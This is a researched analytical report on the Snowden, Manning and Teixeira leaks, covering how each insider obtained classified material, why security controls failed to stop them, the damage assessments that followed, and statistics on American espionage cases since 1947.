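Administrators need write access to do their work, and an accident shows how far Snowden's access extended. In June 2012 he installed a patch, meant to fix a security weakness, on a group of servers that supported NSA field sites. The patch crashed the servers, and several NSA sites lost access to the network. A senior manager then emailed a number of administrators to ask who had installed the patch, and complained that the person had not tested it first.

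Snowden replied to everyone, copied in an executive several levels up and accused the manager of finger-pointing, which earned him a reprimand. The committee thought this quarrel significant, but the crash matters more for judging what an insider could do. A contractor had cut off several sites of a major intelligence agency by mistake, and a manager had to ask around to find out who had done it. Someone trying to cause an outage could presumably have done at least as much.

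Snowden claimed much more. In his first interview, printed in Democracy Now!'s *You're Being Watched* (2013), he said that anyone who wanted to harm the United States from his position could "shut down the surveillance system in an afternoon", but that this was not his intention. He also said that he had the authority to wiretap almost anyone from his desk, including a federal judge. He was arguing that he had acted in good faith, and he appeared more restrained if he could have done more damage. The released text of the House report does not assess either claim. The June crash makes some large disruption plausible, but it does not come close to showing that one person could have stopped the whole system.

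The committee did accuse Snowden of tampering once, in an earlier job at the CIA, but neither its account nor Gellman's amounts to sabotage. The committee's summary says he "doctored his performance evaluations", which the full report describes as changing the font in the agency's performance review software. According to Gellman, Snowden had found a security hole and, with his supervisor's permission, showed how an attacker could exploit it. The demonstration changed how his evaluation looked on the screen but not its content.

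The released report contains no accusation that Snowden deliberately altered or disabled an NSA system. The redacted passages could contain one, but that is unlikely. The committee wrote the summary to discredit him and included faults as minor as arriving late for work and staying up to play video games, so it would almost certainly have mentioned sabotage.

Snowden's case is weaker support than Manning's for the idea that safeguards stop insiders from doing more than leaking. Manning had little power to change anything important, but Snowden could change servers that several NSA sites depended on, and no control described in the inquiry would clearly have stopped him from crashing them on purpose. The most likely reason he did not is that he wanted to publish documents, and an outage would have drawn attention to him before he could leave. Shutting down the servers would still have been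 sabotage rather than a seizure of power, because it would not have given him a weapon or made anyone obey him.

In September 2012 Snowden took an employment test for Tailored Access Operations, the NSA office that breaks into foreign computer networks. The committee says he passed after finding the questions and answers among the files he had copied, and cites a magazine interview with Ledgett, by then the agency's deputy director. Gellman doubts that such an experienced technician would have needed to cheat on an exam routinely given to new military recruits. The office offered him a job at about $70,000 a year, but he thought he deserved nearly $120,000 and did not take it.

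## The Air Force inquiry: how Teixeira took documents under observation

Unlike Snowden's colleagues, who thought his copying was part of his job, Jack Teixeira's colleagues saw that he was reading intelligence unrelated to his work and told him to stop. They later saw him doing it again, but he continued to post secrets to Discord.

The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) is the fullest account of how Teixeira's unit let this happen. The inspector general left Teixeira's motives and crimes to the Justice Department. *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, is the main source on those.

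### Why a technician could read Top Secret intelligence

Teixeira enlisted in September 2019. In June 2021, at 19, he got a Top Secret clearance with approval for compartmented intelligence. That October he began the first of two tours of federal duty at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod. His main job was to maintain and troubleshoot the classified workstations that other members of the 102nd Intelligence Wing used. CBS News described the job as laying fibre optic cables and helping the unit with its technical needs.

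Teixeira needed access to the JWICS network to maintain its equipment, and that access also let him open the intelligence stored there. The inspector general concluded that technicians need access to the system but not to the intelligence on it. Many people in the unit missed this distinction and believed that anyone with the right clearance and a login was allowed to examine whatever they could find on JWICS.

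Nobody at the base checked who should have a login. An organisation outside Otis issued the digital certificates that identify users. The Air Force Inspector General's *Directed Inspection on 102 ISRG, Otis ANGB MA* (2023), for which inspectors visited the unit that May, found that this organisation could not tell whether a request was appropriate or keep up when people changed jobs.

The need-to-know rule had not kept up with computer networks. Under a 1995 executive order, the person who holds information decides whether someone else needs to know it. That works when an officer hands over a folder, but no holder makes that decision when a user runs a search on JWICS. Rules for compartmented intelligence have since added that people may acquire only what their duties require, but few other security standards include this limit, so in practice users were left to police themselves.

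The unit also encouraged its technicians, including Teixeira, to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why the network mattered. The inspector general called this "know your why" effort improper. The briefings went beyond what technicians had to know, and they left people unsure when they could question a colleague's interest in intelligence.

### From typed paragraphs to photographs

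Teixeira used a secure workstation at Otis to run hundreds of searches for classified documents unrelated to his duties. At first he typed what he had learned into Discord in paragraphs. The Justice Department dates the first posts to about January 2022, while the inspector general, relying on the FBI's 2023 assessment, gives February. January is probably the better date, because prosecutors published it after Teixeira pleaded guilty.

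Around January 2023, Teixeira started posting photographs. He reportedly feared being caught transcribing documents at work, so he took printed pages home and photographed them there. By then his superiors had twice ordered him to stop looking into intelligence. It seems possible that the orders changed his method without stopping him, and the new method was worse for the government. Readers could dismiss a typed paragraph from an online acquaintance as made up, but the photographs showed the original pages, nearly all with classification markings.

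*Alleged Air Force leaker shared intel with foreign nationals, FBI says* (Perez, 2023) reported that Teixeira posted in three Discord servers with more than 150 members. Other users then passed the material on.

Counts of the photographs vary. When the inspector general's report came out in December 2023, The Washington Times (2023) reported an allegation of more than 40 images. The Justice Department later referred to images of "hundreds of classified documents". This figure is better to use because it comes from the end of the criminal case, though it excludes any material Teixeira typed out but did not photograph.

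### Four incidents in seven months

In July or August 2022, someone saw Teixeira viewing intelligence on Top Secret websites and told his supervisor. Nobody recorded the incident in writing.

On 15 September a member of the unit saw him doing the same thing and writing on a sticky note. Colleagues confronted him and told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had shredded it. His supervisor and another colleague wrote a memorandum for the record. They told him to stop taking notes on classified information and to stop researching anything he had no need to know.

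At an intelligence briefing on 25 October, Teixeira asked very detailed questions and tried to answer other questions with what sounded like Top Secret information. When leaders in the room asked how highly classified it was, he said that it was classified but also available from open sources, which does not appear to have been true. His superiors ordered him to "cease and desist" from intelligence "deep dives" and filed a second memorandum.

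On 30 January 2023, at about the time Teixeira began posting photographs, a colleague again saw him viewing intelligence. This led to a third memorandum, and more senior members of the squadron learned of three of the incidents. Nobody had yet told the proper security official anything. After internal discussion, the squadron gave security officials what the inspector general called a "substantially minimized version" of its concerns, without the memoranda. The officials took no further action.

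The inspector general found that three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain knew they had to report these incidents and intentionally failed to do so in full, because they feared that security officials might "overreact". They presumably meant that officials might take away his access. The inspector general thought officials would have done roughly that, and they would have had good reason to.

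Discipline was also slow. Because Teixeira was on federal duty, the squadron had to coordinate any formal punishment with a unit at Joint Base Andrews, in Maryland. The inspector general thought supervisors might prefer informal memoranda because these avoided that step. Inconsistent rules also led some members of the wing to believe that telling a supervisor was enough. That may explain why others kept quiet, but the three supervisors understood their duty.

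There is no evidence that the people who observed Teixeira knew he was posting secrets. They saw a technician who kept reading material he shouldn't, and the most innocent explanation was curiosity. Watching him at his desk could not rule out a leak, which is why the rules required them to report the reading itself.

The inspector general said a full report could have shortened the leak by several months. If security officials had cut off Teixeira's access after the incident in September or October, he would have lost it before he began posting photographs, though he had been posting text since early in the year.

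Teixeira's supervisors also did not know that his background check had turned up something negative. The finding did not prevent him from getting a clearance, but it could have justified closer monitoring. Background investigators do not routinely share such details with an applicant's unit.

### Paper and the controls added since Snowden

Teixeira worked nights on a three-person crew. When there was no intelligence mission, the crew had the Top Secret facility to itself, and its main tasks were to keep the heating and air conditioning running and answer the phones. Maintenance work could leave one person alone in part of the building for hours. The unit had no rules about what staff could print and no controls for monitoring print jobs. The inspector general concluded that anyone on the night shift could print large amounts from JWICS without detection.

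The government had built up its defences in the almost nine years between Snowden's departure from Hawaii and Teixeira's first posts. The Air Force had a central office, the Counter-Insider Threat Hub, to combine warning signs from computer monitoring, audits, law enforcement, personnel files and medical staff. Obama's 2011 order required every agency to have a programme of this kind. Digital certificates could tie activity on a classified system to a particular user. The Pentagon had also restricted the discs and drives that Manning and Snowden relied on.

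Teixeira got round the limits on discs and drives by printing documents. Paper can be carried across an air gap as easily as a disc, and software that blocks USB ports does not stop it. The measures that the House Intelligence Committee favoured after Snowden would not have helped either, because Teixeira needed neither an automatic downloader nor removable media.

Teixeira's activity was also too light to stand out. Even 900 searches over the roughly 15 months in which he was posting would come to about two a day. An alarm set to detect bulk copying, which could have caught Manning, would probably have missed him. To catch Teixeira, the software would have had to compare the subject of each search with his duties, which his unit was not doing either.

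The Counter-Insider Threat Hub relied heavily on people to report concerns. An airman was supposed to tell the wing's information protection office, which would pass the concern to the major command, and the command would then file a report with the hub. Concerns about Teixeira did not reach the wing's office. The inspector general wrote that early reports and an ability to spot anomalous behaviour would have made full use of the hub, which suggests that it had neither.

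Security at Otis was loose in other ways. Staff left computers unlocked and followed one another through doors without showing a badge. Inspectors found that 18 of 22 notebooks of classified working papers lacked proper markings, and that nobody kept a record of who knew the combinations to the containers for compartmented material. Members of the unit, who explained that they had worked together for years, tended to assume that anyone in the building had both a clearance and a need to know. The unit's quality control covered its intelligence staff but not the technicians in cyber defence, Teixeira's field.

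### Arrest and prosecution

No security control identified Teixeira. Investigators traced the leak to him in April 2023, after scores of the documents had become public, and the FBI arrested him on 13 April. He had been posting for 14 or 15 months, longer than either Manning or Snowden went unreported, although both took far more material and, unlike him, had not been ordered to stop.

Shortly before his arrest, Teixeira destroyed his devices, deleted his accounts and urged his online acquaintances to do the same. In March 2024 he pleaded guilty to six counts of wilfully retaining and transmitting national defence information. The plea agreement called for 11 to nearly 17 years in prison (Durkin Richer, 2024, *Pentagon leak suspect Jack Teixeira pleads guilty in federal court*). That November, Judge Indira Talwani sentenced him to 15 years in prison and three years of supervised release.

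In March 2025 the military tried Teixeira as well, at a court-martial. He argued that the Air Force was prosecuting him twice for the same offence, but the judge, Colonel Vicki Marcus, disagreed, as Raymond reported for Reuters. He pleaded guilty to obstructing justice, and in return prosecutors dropped a charge of disobeying orders, according to Good Morning America's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to obstructing justice at court-martial*. Marcus gave him a dishonourable discharge and no further time in custody. She refused the prosecution's request for a reprimand and a demotion, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Pentagon leaker pleads guilty to obstructing justice* (2025).

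Teixeira's motive is disputed. Attorney General Merrick Garland said Teixeira was trying to impress anonymous friends online. CBS News reported that at the court-martial, Teixeira described the war in Ukraine as "money-grabbing" and said his punishment was worth it if he had saved a single life. He also asked President Trump's administration to reverse his convictions, so he had a reason to present himself as a dissenter. Garland's explanation fits better with where Teixeira posted, because someone trying to change opinion about a war would more naturally go to a newspaper, as Manning and Snowden did, than to a chat group.

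None of the charges alleged that Teixeira altered a record or tampered with a system. He maintained the computers that intelligence staff used, so he could presumably have disabled some of them, and on a quiet night few people would have been there to notice. As with Snowden, security controls that did so little to prevent the leak are unlikely to be what prevented sabotage. He seems to have been interested only in reading the documents and showing them to other people.

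### Discipline and reforms

From September 2023, the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, ranging from a staff sergeant to colonels. The wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley, lost his post. The Air Force also reassigned the intelligence group's mission to other units, according to Secretary of the Air Force Public Affairs' *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure*. The group resumed its mission on 1 June 2024, after an assessment rated its performance exemplary, according to the Massachusetts National Guard's *102nd Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Group Returns to Mission* (2024).

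The Air Force was investigating itself, which gave it a reason to blame one airman and his immediate superiors. The inspector general called Teixeira the primary cause, but also criticised rules that apply across the service. Inspectors noted that a higher command had examined the unit in October 2021, the month Teixeira began his federal duty, and found no information security concerns.

Reform started with a 45-day Pentagon review of how the military handles secrets, according to MeriTalk. The Air Force then announced stricter enforcement of need to know for electronic and printed information, more guidance on physical security, clearer duties to report worrying behaviour and better training. It also promised that security records would follow people from one assignment to the next. Stricter enforcement for printed information comes closest to addressing Teixeira's method, but the Air Force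 did not explain how it would work. Members of the unit had asked for more specific changes, including more leaders and security staff on site during late shifts and a visible sign of what each person currently needed to see.

### Hundreds of documents against hundreds of thousands

Even if the "hundreds" of documents Teixeira photographed numbered 900, Manning gave WikiLeaks more than 800 times as many. The government thinks Snowden copied 1.5 million, which is an even wider gap. But the number of documents is a poor guide to how sensitive they were. Manning's files came from SIPRNet and were classified no higher than Secret, while many of Teixeira's were Top Secret.

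Teixeira's documents were also more current than Manning's war reports, which were at least six months old when WikiLeaks began publishing them in bulk. Some of Teixeira's documents described troop movements on a particular date in the ongoing war in Ukraine, and others gave the timeline for Western weapons deliveries there.

How Teixeira collected documents helps explain the difference. Manning and Snowden used software to copy whole collections, much of which they never read. Teixeira searched for subjects that interested him and had to read a document before he could summarise it, so he took few documents but chose them for their content. Limits on bulk copying would therefore have reduced the number of documents Manning and Snowden took, but would not have stopped an insider who wanted a few hundred of the most sensitive pages.

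## Damage assessments: what the disclosures cost and changed

After each leak, US agencies reviewed what it had exposed and what harm had followed or could follow. The government calls such a review a damage assessment. Parts of the Manning and Snowden assessments are public. For Teixeira, little is public beyond what prosecutors said around his sentencing.

### How officials assess damage

Before reviewers can assess the damage, they have to find out which documents got out and read them. Within 48 hours of WikiLeaks publishing the Afghan war reports in July 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates told Brigadier General Robert Carr to set up a large review team, according to HuffPost's *Bradley Manning Trial Witness Says Zero Deaths Linked To Names* (2013). The team became known as the Information Review Task Force. A second task force began work on 11 July 2013, five weeks after the first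 Snowden stories. The Defense Intelligence Agency (2013) described this second task force's job as acquiring, sorting and analysing the compromised material before assessing the impact.

Reviewers can count the people a leak exposes fairly easily, but finding out whether those people come to harm is much harder. Suppose a leaked patrol report names a village elder who talked to American soldiers. Reviewers can record that his name is public and try to warn him. But they may never hear about it if he stops talking to soldiers, and if someone shoots him a year later, the killers may have known about him before the leak. It is also hard to tell whether a surveillance target dropped an email account because of a leak, since people change accounts for ordinary reasons too.

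Damage assessments mix facts with statements about what might happen. Manning's lawyers, who had read several of them, made up an example of each for their *Defense Targeted Brief on Absence of Harm* (2012). The factual example was that no sources were compromised because the reports used initials instead of names, and the speculative one was that if some event happened, it "could" harm American efforts. The lawyers argued that "could" means less a year or two after a leak, when reviewers have had time to see whether the harm occurred. This argument is good for visible harm, such as an ambush, but weaker for a potential informant who decides never to come forward.

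The officials who assess the damage work for the government that lost the documents. Manning's lawyers thought this gave official witnesses a motive to exaggerate the harm, out of anger or embarrassment or to back up what their superiors had already told the press. Officials sometimes have reasons to play harm down too, especially when they are trying to reassure allies. Outsiders can seldom check whether an assessment overstates or understates the harm, because publishing the evidence would reveal more secrets.

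### Manning: no known deaths among the people named

On 29 July 2010 Gates warned of "potentially severe and dangerous" consequences on the battlefield, and Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the WikiLeaks operators might already have blood on their hands. On 16 August, however, Gates wrote to the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee that the review so far had found no sensitive intelligence sources or methods compromised, according to an Associated Press story that WBUR carried as *Gates*. He added that the reports named Afghans who had cooperated with the United States, and that this was likely to cause significant harm. The Taliban had promised to punish them, but by mid-October the Pentagon had reported no reprisals.

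The lack of compromised sources was partly due to the network Manning used. SIPRNet carries information classified no higher than Secret, and agencies generally classify the names of their intelligence sources above that level.

The task force finished a 107-page report in June 2011, which BuzzFeed News obtained years later by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Staff from more than 20 agencies had reviewed, line by line, more than 740,000 pages that WikiLeaks was known or believed to have. They concluded that the Afghan material would have no "significant impact" on US operations but could seriously damage intelligence collection by the United States and NATO. They had "high confidence" that the Iraq material would have no direct personal impact on current and former US leaders there. They wrote that the most significant effect would probably be on the lives of "cooperative Afghans,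 Iraqis, and other foreign interlocutors".

BuzzFeed News summed this up as no real harm to US interests. That fairly describes the report's conclusions about military operations, but it leaves out much of the risk described in the report, because the people identified as most at risk were not American. The government also blacked out more than half of the text, and the hidden parts could contain worse findings.

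BuzzFeed News and Manning's lawyers disagree about whether the defence saw the report before the trial. BuzzFeed News wrote that prosecutors cited it selectively while defence lawyers could not read it. But in their June 2012 brief, Manning's lawyers said they had reviewed the task force's assessment and found it favourable. The lawyers were in a better position to know, though they may have seen a different version.

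On 31 July 2013, Carr, the prosecution's first sentencing witness, testified about whether the leak had caused deaths. He said his task force had identified more than 900 Afghan names as potentially at risk. He knew of one Afghan whom the Taliban said they had killed because of the leak, but he acknowledged under questioning that the man's name was not in the documents. The judge, Colonel Lind, said she would disregard the Taliban's claim, HuffPost reported. Carr did not know of any source in Iraq who had died because the reports named them. Journalists had looked for such a case for three years without finding one, according to Courthouse News.

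Some people may have died because of the disclosures without US officials finding out, since officials had no reliable way to investigate every killing in Taliban-controlled villages. But a large number of killings would probably have come to light, because the task force was looking for cases, the prosecution had every reason to present one, and the Taliban were willing to boast about reprisals.

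Carr described other kinds of harm. He said the disclosures had "affected our ability to do our mission" and endangered ground troops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manning's disclosures imperiled U.S. troops, ex-general says* (2013). He also testified that they had revealed tactics, strained relations with some allies and led some Afghans to stop cooperating, according to Reason's *Retired General at Manning Trial*. If he was right about the Afghans, the leak did damage that a count of deaths would not include.

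Manning's lawyers argued on appeal that much of the sentencing evidence was speculation. Carr and another witness, Commander Yousef Aboul-Enein, had told the court what America's enemies "could" do with the documents. The lawyers also objected that Lind had counted the government's efforts to prevent future harm. It is debatable whether those efforts belong in a damage assessment. A leak does use up staff time and money, but how much depends on how worried officials are, and the amount can be large even if no enemy ever uses the documents.

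Officials said beforehand that the diplomatic cables would do far more damage than the war reports. Two days after newspapers began publishing the cables in November 2010, Gates called such descriptions "significantly overwrought" and said he expected "fairly modest" consequences for foreign policy. He said other governments dealt with the United States because it was in their interest, not because they believed it could keep secrets. Two US ambassadors did lose their posts over leaked cables in 2011, when the ambassador to Mexico resigned and Ecuador expelled the ambassador there.

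The State Department drafted its own assessment in August 2011. The next month the complete set of cables appeared online with no names removed, but the department did not update the draft. Manning's lawyers took this as a sign that officials did not expect to find much damage, though it could equally mean that nobody checked.

### Snowden: two reviews and a hidden total

The Pentagon reviewed all 1.5 million documents that the government believes Snowden copied, to determine the maximum possible damage. The intelligence agencies assessed only a small subset, starting with documents that had appeared in the media. They were still working on those in May 2016, according to the House Intelligence Committee, which complained that they had no plans to assess most of the rest. Unlike earlier damage assessments, theirs did not consider Snowden's motives or whether he was working for a foreign state.

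Neither review can show how much damage Snowden did. The Pentagon's review probably overstates the damage from the files it covers, because it allows for the possibility that foreign governments have every document, which nobody has publicly established. The intelligence agencies' review leaves out more than 99 percent of the files, some of which may have reached other governments, so it probably understates the damage.

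The Pentagon's first report on the Snowden leak, from December 2013, called the scope of the compromised knowledge about US intelligence capabilities "staggering". The government released 12 of its 39 pages and withheld all the details that would explain that description, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon report calls Snowden leak 'staggering' but lacks specifics*. The report covered only military material from outside the NSA, so it did not assess the surveillance programmes that the public was debating. Mike Rogers, then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said it confirmed that Snowden's actions were likely to have "lethal consequences for our troops in the field", but the released pages neither support nor contradict his claim.

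By June 2016 the Pentagon had identified 13 high-risk issues, eight of which concerned military capabilities that the released text does not name. The House Intelligence Committee wrote in the summary of its findings that American troops would be at greater risk in a future conflict if Russia or China had the information. The committee also blamed the disclosures for the loss of "intelligence streams that had saved American lives". Its full report lists examples of what the committee calls massive damage, but the government blacked out nearly all of them.

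The cost figures are just as hard to check. In its unclassified summary, the House Intelligence Committee said that even by a conservative estimate, the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to limit the damage and would eventually spend billions. The committee acknowledges in the full report that no estimate exists for all the intelligence agencies together. It relies on a 2015 study of what the NSA and CIA would spend over two years to rebuild their ability to intercept communications, and the government blacked out the amount. The study did not count damaged relationships with foreign governments and companies, or better security across the government. "Billions" is plausible for work on that scale, but the released text does not show how the committee arrived at it.

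The NSA was slow to fix its security after Snowden's leak. Four of the improvements it planned in response were still unfinished in August 2016. That month the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access, the kind Snowden had as an administrator.

### Teixeira: the prosecutors' claims and the war in Ukraine

No detailed damage assessment of Teixeira's leak is public. On the day Teixeira was sentenced, Joshua Levy, the acting US attorney in Massachusetts, told reporters that the information "could cause" exceptionally grave damage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air National Guardsman Teixeira Gets 15 Years for 'Exceptionally Grave' Leak*. In a Justice Department statement the same day, he went further and said the leak had "resulted in" such damage. His remark to reporters repeats the legal definition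 of Top Secret, so it would be true of a leak of any correctly marked Top Secret document. Levy also said that the full extent of the damage would not be clear for several years, which suggests that "could cause" was closer to what the government knew.

Some of the documents were dangerous to expose. They included maps and details of supplies for Ukrainian troops, and Levy said that Teixeira had endangered Americans overseas by sharing information about a foreign adversary's plot to kill them, as reported in GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024). Levy spoke of "immediate operational damage" but did not publicly identify an operation that had failed. Teixeira's lawyer said that his client, unlike the people prosecutors compared him to, had not acted intentionally, which is hard to reconcile with Teixeira's guilty plea to wilfully sharing secrets.

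The leak became public in April 2023, as Ukraine was preparing a counteroffensive. CNN, citing a source close to President Volodymyr Zelensky, reported that Ukraine had changed some of its military plans because of the leak. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Zelensky, replied that the strategy was the same and that tactical plans were always subject to change, according to ThePrint's *Ukraine alters counteroffensive plans after US classified document leak, says CNN report*. Oleksiy Danilov, who led Ukraine's security council, said that very few people knew the plans, according to a Reuters story published by The New Arab as *Ukraine alters counter-offensive military plans after document leak*.

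Mind.ua's *Ukraine kept counteroffensive plan secret from US before Pentagon leak* cites an Associated Press report that Ukraine had kept its battle plans from Washington before the leak because it doubted the Americans could keep a secret. If so, Teixeira could not have exposed the most important plans, because they were not on the American network.

These accounts are compatible, since an army can adjust the details of a plan while its main features stay secret. But Ukrainian officials were unlikely to reveal to Russia any harm the leak had done. Experts also disagreed. The Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon leak makes Ukraine change plans, reveals intel community vulnerability* (2023) reports that the intelligence scholar Thomas Rid ranked the leak among the five biggest of the century, while Phillips O'Brien, who studies defence, was sceptical of the predictions about its impact. The counteroffensive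 began in June 2023 and fell well short of its aims, but Russian minefields and fortifications can explain much of that.

The leak embarrassed US allies more than it alienated them, at least in public. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will Pentagon leak sour US relationship with its allies?*, the documents described senior South Korean officials worrying that artillery shells sold to the United States might end up in Ukraine, against their government's policy. Zelensky complained that he had learned of the leak from the news and called it "unprofitable for us", in an interview quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky says White House did not inform him about intelligence leaks* (2023).

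Days after Teixeira's arrest, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said he had heard nothing to suggest the leak would affect cooperation with allies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Blinken claims classified documents leak has 'not affected' US cooperation with allies* (2023). Levy later told reporters covering the court that the leak had done "long-term enduring damage" to the same relationships. Blinken was trying to calm allies and Levy was defending a long sentence, and neither gave examples that would settle whether the leak had harmed those relationships.

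### What changed after Snowden

Damage assessments leave out what the public gained. Snowden's disclosures had clear effects on American law, partly because they gave people the evidence they needed to sue. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. That June, *The Guardian* published a secret court order that required a Verizon company to give the NSA its customers' phone records every day. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer and sued within a week.

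In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the phone records programme went beyond what Congress had authorised. A month later Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed court approval to request specific ones. In 2020 a second appeals court also held that the old programme had been illegal and said it might have been unconstitutional. It still upheld the four defendants' convictions, because the records had not tainted the evidence against them.

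Ending the programme may have done little harm to security. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

PRISM, another programme that Snowden revealed, remains largely in place after thirteen years of public debate. It collects foreigners' communications from American internet companies under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress renewed more than once after the leak. The government says over 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but a surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March,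 so collection continues. Congress is still arguing over whether to require a warrant before officials search the data for Americans' communications, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

In October 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down the Safe Harbour arrangement, which thousands of companies used to send Europeans' personal data to the United States. The Austrian activist Max Schrems had brought the case in response to Snowden's revelations.

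Technology companies also expanded their use of encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Google and Yahoo encrypted the links between their data centres after reports that the NSA was tapping them. Apple began encrypting most data on iPhones by default in 2014, and WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption to its users' messages in 2016. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that year that Snowden had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by about seven years.

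Clapper regarded this as damage, because encryption also hides terrorists' messages. Snowden's supporters regard the change as one of his main achievements, because it protects ordinary users from criminals and foreign governments. They disagree about how to weigh privacy against surveillance, and more facts about the leak would not resolve that. The companies might eventually have acted without the leak. Even the House Intelligence Committee wrote that some of the disclosures had "exacerbated and accelerated existing trends".

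Officials may also have counted a policy change as damage. In January 2014 President Obama issued a directive that limited how agencies could use intercepted communications and extended some privacy protections to foreigners. A footnote in the House Intelligence Committee's list of damage cites this directive, but the government blacked out the passage the footnote is attached to.

Snowden's defenders are right that he exposed illegal surveillance, and they can cite the appeals court rulings as evidence. The committee is also right that the vast majority of the documents he took had nothing to do with electronic surveillance or privacy. A small part of what he copied was enough to change the law, and he did not need the military files for that.

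The two sides also disagree about whether Snowden could have raised his concerns legally. He says he reported them to more than ten NSA officials, but the committee found no evidence of this. The committee's summary says existing law protected him from retaliation. Its full report is less definite. It acknowledges that the main whistleblower statute for intelligence workers did not explicitly prohibit reprisals, and relies largely on a Pentagon regulation instead.

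### Public debate after Manning

Manning's disclosures did not lead to a comparable change in the law. She said at her trial that she wanted to expose the military's "bloodlust" and start a debate about the wars, according to MPR News' *Manning sentenced in WikiLeaks espionage case* (2013). The disclosures did start that debate. The helicopter video showed an attack that mistakenly killed at least nine people, and the war reports contained details of civilian casualties that the government had not made public. Iraq Body Count, which tallies deaths in the war, estimated that the Iraq reports would add about 15,000 civilian deaths to its count.

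The task force warned that the press or America's adversaries could use the casualty figures to weaken support for the wars. For Manning, that possibility was a reason to publish. A government can reasonably worry about losing public support in wartime, but that harm comes from people learning something true about what their own military has done, which is different from the harm of exposing an informant.

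The leak also made officials warier of sharing information. Clapper predicted in October 2010 that it would have "a very chilling effect" on the sharing that agencies had built up since 2001, WBUR reported. Analysts who lose access to useful reports as a result may miss a threat, and a damage assessment is unlikely to trace that failure back to Manning.

Manning's lawyers later wrote that she "did not harm anyone". Given the evidence about deaths, that may be true in a narrow sense, but she put more than 900 Afghans at risk without their consent. At sentencing she took responsibility for the disclosures and admitted that she should have considered lawful ways of raising her concerns.

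### Influence without control

In all three cases, the effects depended on what other people did with the information. Judges and legislators ended the phone records programme, and Ukrainian commanders decided whether to change their plans. Manning could not make the Army change how it fought after the helicopter video came out, and Snowden could not stop PRISM by revealing it. No public findings suggest that any of the three, or anyone who read their documents, gained control of a military unit.

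A disclosure could still lead to a very large number of deaths. If Russia or China has the files behind the Pentagon's high-risk issues, the worst consequences of Snowden's leak may come in a future war, when an enemy uses what it learned to kill American troops without controlling any American weapons.

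## The wider record of insiders: spies, saboteurs and killers

Manning, Snowden and Teixeira gave their secrets to the press or to friends. Most of the insiders the United States has caught since the Second World War gave secrets to a foreign government, or tried to. A smaller number did other kinds of harm. One locked his employer out of a computer network, some shot their colleagues, and the FBI believes one mailed anthrax spores taken from the Army laboratory where he worked.

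### Seven decades of espionage cases

The Defense Department set up a research centre on personnel security in 1986 in response to the case of the Navy spy John Walker, and the centre has collected espionage cases ever since. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, used that collection to study 209 Americans. Courts convicted most of them, but she also counted people who defected, died or received immunity, if the evidence against them was clear. That is about three people a year, in a country with millions of clearance holders.

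Of the 209, 85 were in uniform, 46 were civil servants and 30 were contractors. Another 46 had jobs with no obvious link to espionage, including a pizza parlour clerk and a taekwondo instructor. Sixty-two held no clearance when they began, and about a third of those relied on an accomplice who had access. Herbig lists only ten of the 85 in uniform as officers, though five have no recorded rank. The largest group of those in uniform, 38 people, came from the middle enlisted ranks.

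Money was the main motive for 102 of the 209. Another 52 acted mainly out of loyalty to another country or cause, and 27 out of resentment, usually about work. The rest wanted to please someone, gave in to pressure, or sought thrills or recognition. Herbig's team inferred these motives largely from press accounts and books, so the numbers are approximate. But money has clearly become less common as the main motive. Of the 67 people who began in 1990 or later, 25 acted mainly for money and 24 mainly out of loyalty to another country or cause. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira did not sell their documents, which makes them less unusual among recent offenders than among Cold War spies.

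*Unauthorized Disclosure* (Sims, 2015), a smaller study written as a master's thesis, looked at 11 well-known cases, including Manning and Snowden, and found a disgruntled employee in ten of them. Her category also included ideology, disillusionment and loyalty, but the share of people in Herbig's data with any degree of resentment or divided loyalty still cannot exceed 59 percent. Famous cases seem to involve grievance more often than ordinary ones, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from three famous people.

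Most spies who managed to pass anything on lasted longer than Manning or Snowden did:

| Began spying | Caught before passing anything | Under 1 year | 1 to 5 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 6 | 14 | 23 | 25 |
| 1980–1989 | 29 | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| 1990–2015 | 19 | 14 | 22 | 12 |

Of the 155 people who passed information, 117 kept going for at least a year and 56 for at least five. Long careers have become rarer, which Herbig finds heartening, but the table overstates the decline because it could not include a spy who began in 2012 and was still undetected in 2015. Marta Velazquez, a government lawyer whom Cuba recruited in 1983, became publicly known as a suspected spy only in 2013, when the United States unsealed her indictment. By then she was living in Sweden, out of reach of extradition.

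Only seven of the 209 were leakers, including Manning. Herbig left Snowden out because he has never stood trial. The number is low mostly because leakers are rarely prosecuted. Between 2005 and 2009, agencies referred 153 leaks to the Justice Department, which identified 14 suspects and indicted none of them. Leaking is common in Washington, but Manning and Snowden stand out for the amount they took.

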